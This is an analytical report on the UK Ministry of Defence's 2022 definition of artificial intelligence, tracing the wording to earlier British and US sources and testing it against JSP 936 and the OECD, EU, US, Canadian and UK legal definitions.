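# The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 definition of artificial intelligence

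## The 2022 documents and the origin of the definition

In June 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) published a strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) and a policy statement on using the technology safely and responsibly. Both documents contain a one-sentence definition of AI. It describes AI as a family of general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that, like electricity, have uses across many industries and activities. Most of the sentence comes from older British texts. The MoD's internal rules on AI, issued two years later, use a different definition.

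### The strategy and the companion policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) was published on 15 June 2022 with a foreword by Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary. The same day Quin (2022), the minister for defence procurement, told Parliament that the aim was to modernise the armed forces rapidly and secure their military edge. The strategy's four objectives are to make the department "AI ready", to adopt AI "at pace and scale", to strengthen the British defence AI industry, and to shape how AI develops worldwide. Its intended readers are senior leaders across the department and the forces, which the MoD together calls "Defence". The strategy plans for the adoption of AI in uses ranging from office administration to the front line, so a narrow definition would have suited it poorly.

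*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the companion policy, sets out how the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) should use AI. In Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the minister describes it as a framework of controls for all AI-enabled military capabilities throughout their working lives. The policy contains ethical principles that the MoD wrote with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, after more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. An annex gives the MoD's position on lethal autonomous weapons.

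### One definition, two wordings

Under the heading "What is Artificial Intelligence?", the strategy's overview says the MoD understands AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies, any of which may enable machines to ...". The last clause singles out machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in sample data and applies them to new data, without using the term. The companion policy repeats the definition word for word.

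Section 1.1.1 of the strategy, on the significance of AI, words the definition slightly differently. It describes the tasks as ones that "would traditionally require" human or biological intelligence and gives four examples: "recognising patterns, learning from experiences, making predictions and enabling actions to be taken".

The MoD does not explain the change, which may just be loose editing. But the wording matters to one of the standard objections to definitions of this type, because machines taking over tasks changes what "normally" requires human intelligence but not what "traditionally" required it. Although the strategy uses the verb "defines" only for the "traditionally" version, in section 1.1.1, the "normally" version has the better claim to be the official text. It appears in both documents, and in the companion policy it is under the heading "Defining Artificial Intelligence".

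### What the MoD added to the national wording

Nine months earlier, in September 2021, the government had published a National AI Strategy with its own definition of AI. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 strategy quotes that definition, with attribution, just below the ministry's own, in a list of "overlapping technologies". It gives a third definition a few pages later.

| Part of the sentence | National wording (2021) | Strategy overview and companion policy (2022) | Strategy, section 1.1.1 (2022) |
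|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | "Machines" | "a family of general-purpose technologies" | the same |
| What it does | "perform tasks" | "may enable machines to perform tasks" | the same |
| The yardstick | "normally requiring human intelligence" | "normally requiring human or biological intelligence" | "would traditionally require human or biological intelligence" |
| Learning | "especially when the machines learn from data how to do those tasks" | the same | the same |
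| Examples | none | none | four |

The MoD's definition clearly derives from the one in the national AI strategy. The learning clause is identical in both, and the MoD had the national text when it wrote its own. Wallace's foreword calls the defence strategy a key element of the national strategy.

The MoD added the words "or biological" and, more significantly, a new opening. The national wording defines AI as the machines themselves, whereas the MoD's 2022 wording defines it as the technologies that may give machines an ability. Under the 2022 definition, a warship may contain AI but is not itself AI. This suits a department that mostly buys ships, vehicles and software systems in which AI is one component among many.

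The MoD names no source for "general-purpose", but the companion policy makes clear why the idea appealed. That policy calls AI a "general enabling technology" and compares it to electricity, citing the computer scientist Andrew Ng. It argues that planners of a major system decide what they want and then deal with safety through design, manufacture, use and disposal, rather than first asking whether the likely presence of electricity makes the system unsafe. The MoD wants to treat AI in the same way, and warns that limits set at the outset would risk being "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated". Calling AI "general-purpose" therefore fits a policy of judging each system by how it works and not ruling out uses of AI in advance. The MoD concedes "important differences" between AI and electricity but does not list them. The comparison needs that list because AI, unlike electricity,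 can be used to select targets.

### The Biscuit Book

The phrase "human or biological intelligence" predates the 2022 documents. *The Dstl Biscuit Book* (Torres Torres, Hart and Emery, 2019), a beginner's guide produced by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MoD's research agency, defined AI as "theories and techniques" that allow computer systems to "perform tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence".

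Much of that phrase does not, on its own, show where the definition came from. By then, AI was commonly defined by reference to tasks that normally require human intelligence, and the US Department of Defense had used nearly the same words in 2018. The words "or biological" are much less common, and they appear in exactly the same place in the 2022 definition.

The MoD's diagram is too similar to the one in the Biscuit Book for the two to have been drafted independently. Both have three overlapping circles for data science, AI and machine learning, with typical techniques written inside them. The MoD printed its version next to its definition of AI. The eleven labels are the same, including the clumsy "non-ML based" natural language processing (software that handles human language without machine learning), except that "descriptive analytics" in the Biscuit Book is "descriptive analysis"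 in the text of the strategy. The MoD credits the definitions under its diagram to the National AI Strategy and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and does not mention the Biscuit Book there.

The word "family" may also come from the guide, though the evidence is weaker. Torres Torres and colleagues write that AI "isn't a single thing, but a collection of different methods", and describe methods often included "within the AI family". The MoD's opening phrase expresses the same idea, but "family" is a common word for a group of techniques, and the MoD might have chosen it independently.

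The guide also helps explain the word "biological", which the strategy leaves undefined. It refers to "human or animal-like intelligence" when it describes the general objective of AI methods, so "biological" presumably means the intelligence of animals. The guide's definition includes a note in brackets that the intelligence in question is "very limited", but the MoD took over the phrase without this caveat. The phrase may be older than the guide, since Dstl drew on an "AI Micropedia" by Mercedes Torres Torres, then at the University of Nottingham.

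In 2024 a witness told a House of Commons committee that whole paragraphs of the strategy were "lifted from what we wrote in 2018". The witness was complaining about slowness and did not mention the definition, so the testimony supports only the claim that the MoD assembled the strategy partly from older material.

### The four examples

The examples in section 1.1.1 closely match those in the US Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018). The summary describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as "recognizing patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions, making predictions, or taking action".

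The British list has four of the five activities in the American list, in the same order, and leaves out "drawing conclusions". In both texts the list comes directly after the definition and is introduced by "for example". Any one of these activities could appear in any description of AI, but borrowing is by far the most likely explanation for four in the same order. It is less certain how the list reached the MoD, which cites no source at that point and may have taken it from a third document that had already copied the American one.

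The change from the American "taking action" to the British "enabling actions to be taken" looks deliberate. The British wording leaves open who acts, whereas in the American version the machine does. This is consistent with the rest of the 2022 definition, where technologies "enable", and with a policy that insists on human involvement in weapons. It is impossible to tell from the text whether the drafters had weapons in mind.

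### The wording after 2022

The rest of the organisation did not widely adopt the MoD's new definition, and Dstl continued to use its own. Its *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, published in July 2023, described AI as "theories, tools, technologies and techniques" for performing tasks that normally require human or biological intelligence, and credited the first Biscuit Book rather than the strategy.

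Three months later the British Army (2023) set out its own approach to AI and returned to the national wording, which it judged "sufficient for Defence and this document". Its paper cites the 2022 strategy several times but does not use the strategy's definition. The Army also miscopied the national wording, writing that machines "learn from data and how to do those tasks". For cases that need a legal definition, the paper refers readers to the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers screen company takeovers.

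Part 1 of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), from November 2024, is a directive that all MoD staff must apply throughout the life of a system. Its stated purpose is to put the 2022 companion policy into practice, but it does not use that policy's definition of AI. The MoD instead adopts the National AI Strategy's position that "no single definition of AI is suitable across its range of applications", and offers the strategy's wording as a "general characterisation". The MoD also considers the legal definition, which it says has "greater clarity but is arguably less helpful for practical purposes".

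The MoD cites "broad consensus" as its reason for following the National AI Strategy, but does not explain why it did not use its own wording from two years earlier. Consistency across government is a plausible motive. A project team deciding whether its software falls under the rules therefore starts from the national wording, which does not include "family", "general-purpose" or "biological".

In practice the team may not notice, because the rules depend very little on the definition. JSP 936 accompanies it with a chart of techniques that the MoD calls "deliberately vague and incomplete", reasoning that a full list would be futile to attempt and might shut out future developments. It then lists examples that are in scope, such as object-recognition software for surveillance, and out of scope, such as predictive text on commercial phone messaging services, and tells readers to use judgement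 where AI and other software blend together. The ideas behind the 2022 additions also survive elsewhere in JSP 936, which calls AI "a cross-cutting technology" and describes robots as doing work normally done by humans "or other living entities". The chart includes ant colony optimisation, a search method modelled on foraging ants, which fits "human or biological intelligence" better than "human intelligence" alone.

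The wording of the companion policy's title has lasted better than the policy's definition of AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the officials responsible for AI in each part of the department, still describes the goal as an "ambitious, safe and responsible approach".

### The promised successor

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) is a letter to all personnel dated 10 June 2026. John Healey, then Defence Secretary, signed it with the Chief of the Defence Staff and three other senior leaders. They promised "a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and further development of the MoD's legal and ethical framework for AI. Each area of Defence would write its own implementation plan in response to the new approach.

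The letter does not define AI. It refers to models "surpassing PhD-level intelligence", access to frontier models (the most capable ones), and swarms of uncrewed systems. This is a much narrower picture of AI than the MoD's 2022 diagram, which covered rule engines and symbolic logic, but the letter is meant to hurry people along, so it is poor evidence of a new definition. The UK Ministry of Defence's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, a press release on the taskforce launched with the letter, describes moving "from strategy and pilots to delivery".

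The MoD appears not to have published the new Strategic Approach by early December 2026. *Armed Forces* (2026), the department's written answer to Parliament on 17 July, lists its main investments in AI and autonomy, including £1.8 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web", but does not mention a new AI strategy. The government then changed. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed a military AI partnership with Ukraine in August and announced another with the United States in September. These partnerships show that the government is still interested in the technology, but it is unclear whether the new ministers will keep to the June plan for a strategy.

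Until they publish one, the 2022 definition remains the latest in an MoD strategy for AI. JSP 936 could change first, because the MoD undertook to review it at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

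## What each clause covers, and the objections to it

Taken literally, the 2022 definition covers far more than the MoD probably intended. Most of its clauses widen it or leave its limits unclear, and none excludes much.

### The clauses

"A family of general-purpose technologies" refers to techniques, so a drone that steers with AI is not itself AI. The MoD usually calls such a system "AI-enabled". The term "general-purpose" excludes little, because almost any technique is general if described broadly enough. For example, the search method inside a single-purpose chess program can also plan a delivery route.

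"May enable" requires only a possible contribution. A processor and a camera are both general-purpose technologies that may help a machine to recognise a face, so both meet the definition. Electricity meets it too, so the technology that the ministry compares to AI would itself count as AI. A sensible reader would assume that the technology has to provide the ability itself and not just support it, which would exclude a power supply, but the definition does not include this requirement. In JSP 936 the UK Ministry of Defence closed this gap by using "AI" only for behaviours implemented in software.

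The word "may" has an advantage, though, because it lets the 2022 wording cover a prototype that keeps failing, and safety rules ought to cover systems that do not yet work. The national wording covers machines that "perform" tasks, so it arguably excludes that prototype.

"Normally requiring" is ambiguous. It could mean that the task takes intelligence when a person does it, which gives the definition a fixed boundary but includes arithmetic. Or it could mean that people still usually do the task. This reading excludes calculators, but the boundary moves whenever machines take over another job. Software that recognises objects in surveillance images would stop being AI once analysts no longer did that work by eye, just when the armed forces had come to depend on it. The "traditionally" version of the definition avoids this problem but includes calculators again.

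The MoD does not apply the clause strictly in its own strategy. It describes explosive boats that Houthi forces in Yemen sent against ships, and says such systems may be limited to following GPS waypoints. It then warns that the spread of AI could give such groups far more dangerous weapons. The MoD writes as if the boats lacked AI, but its definition seems to cover the waypoint software, because steering a boat to a target is a helmsman's job.

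"Or biological" extends the definition to abilities for which people rely on animals. Armies use dogs to find explosives by smell, for example, and a sensor that did the same job would fit the 2022 definition better than the national wording. Many animals navigate by landmarks, and the strategy describes a driverless ground vehicle project, ATLAS, that similarly uses features in camera images to find its way without GPS. People navigate by landmarks too, so the national wording also covers ATLAS. One objection to the addition is that it sets no lower limit on intelligence. If a moth following a scent upwind shows biological intelligence, a good deal of ordinary control equipment qualifies as AI.

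The clause "especially when the machines learn from data" only adds emphasis, so a system that does not learn is still AI if it meets the rest of the definition. The emphasis matches the MoD's engineering standards. According to JSP 936, the main defence standard for software safety addresses machine learning but no other kind of AI, so safety-related AI that does not learn may need extra measures that nobody has yet developed.

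### Five test cases

The verdicts in the two middle columns of this table are analysis, not MoD rulings. The last column gives the MoD's published position.

| System | Does the task normally require intelligence? | Does the system learn from data? | MoD position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule engine | Yes, if it replaces someone's judgement | No | Inside AI in the 2022 diagram |
| Pocket calculator | Historically yes, today no | Usually no | None; arithmetic is not in the 2022 diagram |
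| Image classifier | Yes | Yes | In scope of JSP 936 when used for surveillance |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | In or out of scope of JSP 936, depending on use |
| Ship's defence against hypersonic missiles | Unclear, since no person could do it | Depends on the design | An example in the companion policy of why constant human supervision may be unsuitable |

A rule engine applies if-then rules that people have written, such as "if a ship turns off its tracking signal near an undersea cable, alert the watch officer." The 2022 diagram places rule engines where data science and AI overlap, so they counted as AI. It is unclear whether they still do under JSP 936, the current rules. Its chart of AI techniques includes expert systems, which typically chain such rules together, but its text gives propositional logic as an example of a "non-AI" approach. Propositional logic can express many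 if-then rules, and it is the simplest branch of symbolic logic, which the 2022 diagram puts inside AI.

Calculators are harder to exclude from the definition than they seem, because the JSP 936 chart also lists linear regression (fitting a straight line to data points), which many school calculators can do. Such a calculator learns from data, in a minimal sense, how to predict a number. It arguably satisfies every clause of the definition, but nobody would want to carry out an AI risk assessment on it.

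Image classifiers and large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions, clearly fit the definition. Both learn from data how to do tasks that people normally do, such as labelling pictures and drafting letters.

The example of the ship's defence comes from the companion policy, where the UK Ministry of Defence argues that a vessel under hypersonic attack may need defences that detect a threat and open fire faster than a human could react. It is odd to say that this task normally requires human intelligence, because human intelligence is too slow for it. The definition does cover the system if the task is described more generally, since people do decide whether an approaching object is a threat and whether to shoot at it. But then whether a system counts as AI depends on how its task is described, and a project team that wanted its system outside the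 rules could choose a description that excludes it.

### Payne's objections

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, objects to measuring AI against human intelligence at all. In *Bright Prospects, Big Challenges*, a book chapter on British defence AI, Payne (2024) argues that AI can do things far beyond human intelligence, such as exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computers at great speed. The strategy also refers to AI's potential to "supplement or replace human intelligence", but Payne thinks AI does neither because it makes decisions of a different kind.

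Payne treats the national wording as the MoD's definition and does not discuss the words "or biological", which the MoD's version adds. Those words answer part of his complaint, because the definition no longer compares machines only with people. They do not address his example of breaking into computers, which animals do not do either.

However, his example is less damaging than it first appears, because the yardstick sets only a minimum for what counts as AI. Human specialists look for weaknesses in software, so a machine that does this a thousand times faster still qualifies. Only tasks that no living thing performs cause real trouble, and those are rarer. In *UK's AI Technologies*, a briefing on national security, Payne (2025) himself introduces AI as technologies that let machines do tasks "traditionally requiring human" intelligence, so he seems to find the yardstick useful for explaining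 AI to newcomers, even though he criticises it.

Payne's other objection is to the definition's breadth, which he calls "a mixed blessing". A broad definition can accommodate many technologies and tasks, but he worries that the range of activities could make the MoD's reforms less coherent and focused. This objection is stronger against the 2022 definition than against the wording he quotes, because "may enable" and "or biological" make it broader.

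Payne gives no example of a reform that lost direction because of a loose definition. The technology news site TechInformed reported that in January 2025 the Commons Defence Committee found a gap between "rhetoric and reality" in the MoD's use of AI, and said the department still treated AI "as a novelty". A Lords committee had urged the government in December 2023 to turn "ambitious, safe and responsible" into practice, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. Both criticisms are about delivery, and slow delivery has more obvious causes than a loose definition. The strategy warned of a "severe skills deficit" and of data that the department stored in silos or threw away. The committees' findings therefore support Payne's argument only weakly.

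### The case for breadth

The MoD's comparison with electricity supports a broad definition. On this view, checks throughout a system's life keep it safe, so a broad definition increases control by ensuring that no software is exempt from those checks.

JSP 936 adds the practical argument that a full list of techniques would soon be out of date. Its "deliberately vague and incomplete" chart runs from expert systems to large language models and diffusion models, which generate images. Events since 2022 support this argument. The strategy's diagram has no entry for large language models, only a general one for natural language processing, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months after the strategy appeared. The 2022 definition covered ChatGPT without amendment, whereas a closed list of techniques would have needed rewriting almost at once.

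A fast-moving field is a good reason to leave a list open, but it does not explain why the definition is vague or why the MoD cannot decide whether something as old as propositional logic counts as AI.

The electricity comparison holds up less well. Payne accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology, or is becoming one, but thinks comparisons with electricity or the internal combustion engine miss what is distinctive about it. He prefers to call it a decision-making technology. There is some support for his view in the companion policy, where the UK Ministry of Defence lists unpredictable behaviour in new environments among the challenges of AI. It also lists the danger of a "responsibility gap" between systems that take decisions and the commanders who answer for them, which does not arise with electricity because electricity takes no decisions.

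By 2024 the MoD had itself moved away from comparing AI to electricity, which nobody has to justify installing on a ship. JSP 936 calls for a judgement of the risks of adopting AI instead of existing technology, and advises teams to record their reasons for every AI component whose risk they rate as major or higher.

### What the rules cover in practice

The definition is so broad that JSP 936 needs its own list of what is in and out of scope. The MoD concedes there that it is "impossible to be precise" about the range of technologies and applications. It instead ties scope to existing risk management, and in particular to whether the item was developed or bought to meet a specific defence need.

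The list shows that the underlying technology has little bearing on whether a system is in scope. Large language models used in human resources applications are in scope, as are tools that help commanders choose between courses of action. Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that also runs on large language models, is out of scope where the risk from the material it produces is low. Publicly available search engines are also out of scope, although they rely heavily on machine learning. Staff who use these out-of-scope products still have to keep information secure and check the output.

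This approach is sensible, because a routine email does not need the same scrutiny as a target list. But it means that purpose and risk decide how much scrutiny a system gets, when one might expect the definition to decide that. The definition still matters for borderline software built for the armed forces, because teams must identify every in-scope digital system that contains AI as AI-based. A team that convinces itself that its rule engine is "non-AI" avoids the label and the checks that come with it.

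The list still matters because the government has kept JSP 936 central to its policy. In a written answer of October 2025 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025)), Luke Pollard, then a defence minister, called JSP 936 the principal framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI.

### Counting the money

The definition's breadth also makes spending on AI hard to measure. In December 2023 the Lords committee asked the MoD to publish its annual spending on AI. The UK Government replied in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that authoritative figures were "extremely challenging" to provide because AI is a "general-purpose enabling technology". It explained that AI is usually one part of a larger system and that programme budgets do not list it separately. It compared the problem to putting a value on the AI in a smartphone. The MoD was looking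 for "medium-term solutions" that would give a better picture of this spending.

Two years later, the count still depended on what officials chose to call AI. Pollard said the department had awarded two AI contracts since July 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026), but added that "many more contracts, not classified as AI" would contain elements of it. The 2022 strategy had mentioned over 200 AI-related research and development programmes. The figures don't contradict each other, since programmes are not contracts, but the gap between them gives an idea of how much the classification affects the count.

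The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, finally put figures on spending on "AI and autonomy": £380 million in 2026–27, rising to £1.3 billion in 2029–30, or about £3.6 billion over the four years. The AI programmes that the plan names individually come to £300 million over the same period, a twelfth as much. The MoD says its AI investment will be "much larger than specific AI programmes" because AI is part of so many others. The larger figure also includes autonomy, while uncrewed systems have a separate line, and a drone that flies itself could plausibly belong in either. The plan's overall summary of spending by area has no line for AI.

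Spending labelled as AI is fairly easy to trace. UK Parliament's *Defence* (2026) records that in August 2026 the MoD told Parliament that £7.2 million of a £200 million package for an AI investment fund and related initiatives was existing activity. Spending on AI inside ships, aircraft and software contracts is harder to trace, and a narrower definition would only partly solve the problem. If the MoD counted only machine learning, it would still have to separate the cost of a trained model from the cost of the radar around it. The 2024 reply is therefore partly a complaint about accounting. But a department that cannot say what it spends on AI will struggle to show that its reforms have the focus Payne asks for.

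### The autonomy diagram

The 2022 strategy comes closest to grading AI in a diagram headed "Levels of Oversight & Control". It shows five steps, on a scale from manual operation through automation to autonomy:

1. Human operated.
2. Operator assistance, where the system helps the operator.
3. Task autonomy, where the system independently carries out pre-set tasks that an operator starts.
4. Conditional autonomy, where the operator selects an action and the system carries it out under supervision in specified conditions.
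5. Highly autonomous, where the system makes its own decisions within goals that people have set.

Bands underneath show the technologies involved. The bands for data science, physical robots and the automation of business processes run the full width. "Narrow AI", the usual term for systems that handle a limited range of tasks, starts at step 3. "General AI", which usually means a system that can handle most tasks a person can, appears only under step 5.

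The steps measure how much a system does without an operator, so they are not a ladder of ability with general AI at the top. A simple device can work alone for months, while a very capable language model that only answers questions belongs at step 2, where the diagram shows no AI. The strategy's own showcase, a machine learning engine that the British Army tried out on an exercise in May 2021, may also belong at step 2. It gave soldiers planning support, took significantly less time than a human team and produced results at least as good. It could also be placed at step 3, because an operator starts it and it then processes the data by itself.

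The MoD uses "autonomous" too inconsistently to settle such cases. In the strategy, it describes tiny reconnaissance drones as flying "autonomously" when they follow a predefined path. In JSP 936, it contrasts autonomous systems with automated ones, which only perform pre-programmed actions, and on that basis the same drones would be automated.

The diagram also gives no measurable test or score that an official could use to tell when narrow AI becomes general. Narrow AI continues to step 5, so a highly autonomous system need not be a general one. In its letter of June 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence still compares AI with people, referring to models that surpass "PhD-level intelligence", but does not connect that comparison to any of the five steps. An official could not tell from the diagram whether one of those models counts as general AI.

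## How other official definitions differ

Official definitions of AI differ in whether they define it as a technology, an ability of machines or a whole system, and in their test for what counts. The 2022 definition describes technologies and compares them with human or animal intelligence. Most recent laws define AI as a system and use how it works as the test. This avoids some of the problems of comparing machines with humans, but it does not settle whether software that follows hand-written rules is AI.

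### Definitions that compare machines with people

Canada's definition is similar to the MoD's. In their AI strategy, the Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces define AI as the capability of a computer to do things "normally associated with human cognition, such as reasoning, learning, and self-improvement". This defines AI as an ability, whereas the MoD defines it as the technologies behind that ability. "Associated with" is also looser than the MoD's "requiring", because machines can do many of the tasks people associate with thinking without doing any thinking.

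Canada's Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces (DND/CAF) are more open than the MoD about the fact that what counts as AI changes over time. They acknowledge that many older technologies "are no longer considered AI at all", but they don't list them, so a project team gets little help in deciding whether an old rule-based system still counts.

The MoD sets no upper limit on the AI it covers, but the Canadian strategy excludes general AI, meaning a system that can perform any cognitive task at least as well as a human, because experts disagree on when or whether anyone will build it. The 2022 British strategy includes general AI in its autonomy diagram.

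The Canadian exclusion relies on a description of AI that quickly became outdated. The strategy's web page, dated March 2024, describes even the most advanced AI as narrow tools for specific tasks and lists "Cannot learn across problems" among AI's weaknesses. A single language model can now write software, interpret images and draft reports. The strategy probably still covers such a model, because "any cognitive task" is a very demanding standard and DND/CAF include generative AI in their discussion. But the model is not narrow in their sense either, and they have no category between narrow AI and AI that can perform any cognitive task.

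In a 2020 survey of technology trends, NATO's Science and Technology Organization adopted the US Department of Defense's 2018 definition of AI, which refers to tasks that normally require human intelligence. A NATO definition of autonomy, reproduced by the UK Ministry of Defence in JSP 936, makes no comparison with humans. It describes a system that responds to uncertain situations by "independently composing and selecting among different courses of action", which can apply to a machine that reacts faster than any person.

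### Definitions that ask how a system works

The most influential definition of this kind comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, which revised it in November 2023. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) quotes the revised text in full. The OECD definition covers any machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. These outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and the system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. A second sentence adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

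The OECD's definition does not mention human intelligence, so Payne's example of software that attacks computers at superhuman speed poses no problem for it, and neither does a task that no living thing performs. What counts as AI depends instead on the meaning of "infers", which the OECD interprets broadly. In its explanatory memorandum of March 2024, the OECD accepts that a system's objectives may be implicit in rules that people wrote, such as a driving system's rule to stop at a red light.

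The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined" objectives. The OECD dropped that phrase in its 2023 revision because it fits poorly with models that pick up some of their aims from training data. The revision also added "content" to the list of outputs, which made it clear that the definition covers text and image generators.

Australia's defence department used the OECD definition because the Australian government had already adopted it. Like the MoD, the department calls AI "a general purpose technology", but only in its introduction rather than in the definition. That seems the better place for the idea, because it explains why AI matters to a defence department but is of little use for deciding whether a given program is AI.

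Defining a system also suits the Australian rules, because it is much easier to make one person answerable for a system than for a family of technologies. The rules require an identifiable official, called the Accountable Officer, to answer for the actions and outcomes of each AI-enabled function and to document the handover when the job passes to someone else. They cover all AI technologies, including frontier models, in combat and support roles. Unlike JSP 936, they have no list of exempt office products and rely on controls in proportion to the risk.

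The United States has put an older version of the same approach into federal law. Section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code, as Saint Louis University reproduces it in a library guide, defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". Such systems use inputs from machines and people to do three things:

- perceive real and virtual environments
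- turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner"
- use the models to suggest options for information or action.

This definition is more demanding than the OECD's because it describes stages inside the system. It also refers to human-defined objectives and does not mention content, two features that the OECD changed in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence*, a topic page from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, uses the same wording. Congress has also defined AI in other ways. Section 238 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 lists five alternatives, among them a system "designed to think or act like a human".

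### The EU's definition and its military exclusion

Article 3(1) of the EU's 2024 AI Act is close to the OECD text. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, operates with some degree of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that a model that doesn't change after release still counts.

The OECD and the EU define AI in almost the same words, but the EU narrowed its definition in Recital 12, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble. The recital excludes systems that rely on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Simple if-then software therefore probably counts as AI under the OECD's definition but not under the EU's.

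The European Commission tried to clarify the boundary in guidelines of February 2025. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, simple statistical prediction, some established methods of mathematical optimisation, and what the Commission calls classical heuristics. One of its examples of a classical heuristic is a chess program that scores positions by a fixed formula and searches possible moves, using a search method that qualifies as AI under the Ministry of Defence's 2022 definition.

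The guidelines do not fully resolve the matter, because they also count early medical expert systems as AI. Engineers wrote doctors' knowledge into these programs, which then drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. The difference seems to be that an expert system reasons from stored knowledge to a conclusion nobody wrote in advance, whereas an excluded program only carries out instructions. Real software often does both. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority over what the definition means. The Commission's November 2025 proposals to simplify the Act did not change Article 3(1).

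The EU AI Act's definition may not matter to a defence ministry, because the Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. It would cover a French warship's missile defences, while a British warship's would fall outside the Act anyway because the UK is not in the EU. The exclusion is limited to exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so if a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to a civilian port, the Act applies to the civilian use.

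### The UK's legal definition

Britain's legal definition combines the two approaches. It is in the UK Government's *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), a set of regulations that determine which company takeovers the buyer must report to ministers. There, AI means technology that enables people to program or train a device or software to do all of the following, with a view to achieving a specific objective:

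- perceive environments through the use of data
- interpret data using automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities"
- make recommendations, predictions or decisions.

The regulations list nine cognitive abilities, including reasoning, perception, planning and decision-making. They do not call these abilities human, but the processing would presumably approximate the abilities of people or animals.

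Like the 2022 definition, the one in British investment law describes a technology rather than a machine. The regulations borrow the meaning of "technology" from export control law, where it refers broadly to the information needed to develop, produce or use goods or software. On a strict reading, AI is therefore a kind of know-how under these regulations. This suits a law about who may buy a company, since buyers often want its know-how.

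The main difference from the 2022 definition is that the regulations join their three functions with "and", so they require all three, as well as an objective. The MoD's wording covers any technology that may help a machine do even one task requiring intelligence. Neither a camera nor electricity meets the regulations' definition.

A company that works on AI is covered only if it researches AI, or develops or produces things that use it, for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. The law firm Shoosmiths' *National Security & Investment Act (updated)* describes this list as a narrowing, made in the July 2021 draft to exclude more benign uses.

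In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence credited the definition in the regulations with "greater clarity" but chose the national wording as arguably more practical. It still finds the legal definition a "useful perspective" on the use of AI in decision-making. However, JSP 936 prints a different version from the one in the regulations. Its version reads "Technology designed to approximate cognitive abilities including", followed by eight of the nine abilities, omitting organisation. It no longer lists perceiving an environment, producing a recommendation and pursuing an objective as separate requirements. The word "including" also turns the closed list of abilities into an open one.

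The comparison is weaker because the shortened version omits much of what makes the original clear. A spreadsheet that sorts a maintenance schedule arguably approximates planning, so it could meet the version in JSP 936. It would be less likely to meet the definition in the regulations, which also requires it to perceive an environment. The MoD's judgement may still be right about the full text, because many of the department's programs summarise documents or answer questions, and a project team could argue at length over whether a program that reads a document is perceiving an environment.

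### Three systems under each definition

The table applies the main definitions to three systems. The missile-defence rule set fires when a radar track crosses engineers' hand-written limits for speed, height and heading. The image classifier learned from labelled photographs to recognise vehicles. The verdicts are this report's analysis, since no court or ministry has ruled on these cases.

| Definition | What it defines | Hand-coded missile-defence rules | Trained image classifier | Large language model |
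|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoD, 2022 | Technologies | Probably AI, depending on how one describes the task | AI | AI |
| UK regulations, 2021 | Technology, as know-how | Probably AI | AI | Probably AI |
| OECD, 2023, and Australian defence | A system | Probably AI | AI | AI |
| EU AI Act | A system | Outside the Act if exclusively military; otherwise probably not AI | AI, but outside the Act if exclusively military | AI, but outside the Act if exclusively military |
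| US Code, section 9401 | A system | Uncertain | AI | AI |
| Canadian defence strategy | An ability of computers | Uncertain | AI | AI, unless it becomes general AI |

The classifier clearly counts as AI under every definition, because it learns from data, does something people do by eye and produces a prediction. The language model qualifies almost as clearly. The US statute does not mention content, but a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, so it literally makes predictions. Under the UK regulations, it is again unclear whether reading text amounts to perceiving an environment.

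The definitions differ on whether a weapon system that follows fixed rules counts as AI. Such a system perceives its surroundings by radar and decides whether to fire, and the UK regulations list decision-making as one of nine cognitive abilities. The regulations also refer to "programming or training", so a system does not have to learn to qualify. A company that developed one would probably fall under the reporting regime too, because the software tracks objects. The case for including the system is weakest on the phrase "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", since an engineer could fairly reply that the design approximates nothing and only compares numbers with limits.

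It is unclear whether the software meets the US statute's requirement for automated analysis that turns perceptions into models. An estimate of where a missile is heading is arguably a model, but software that only checks each radar reading against a limit produces no real model. The Canadian definition could include the rule set because it substitutes for an officer's reasoning, or exclude it as an older technology that no longer counts as AI.

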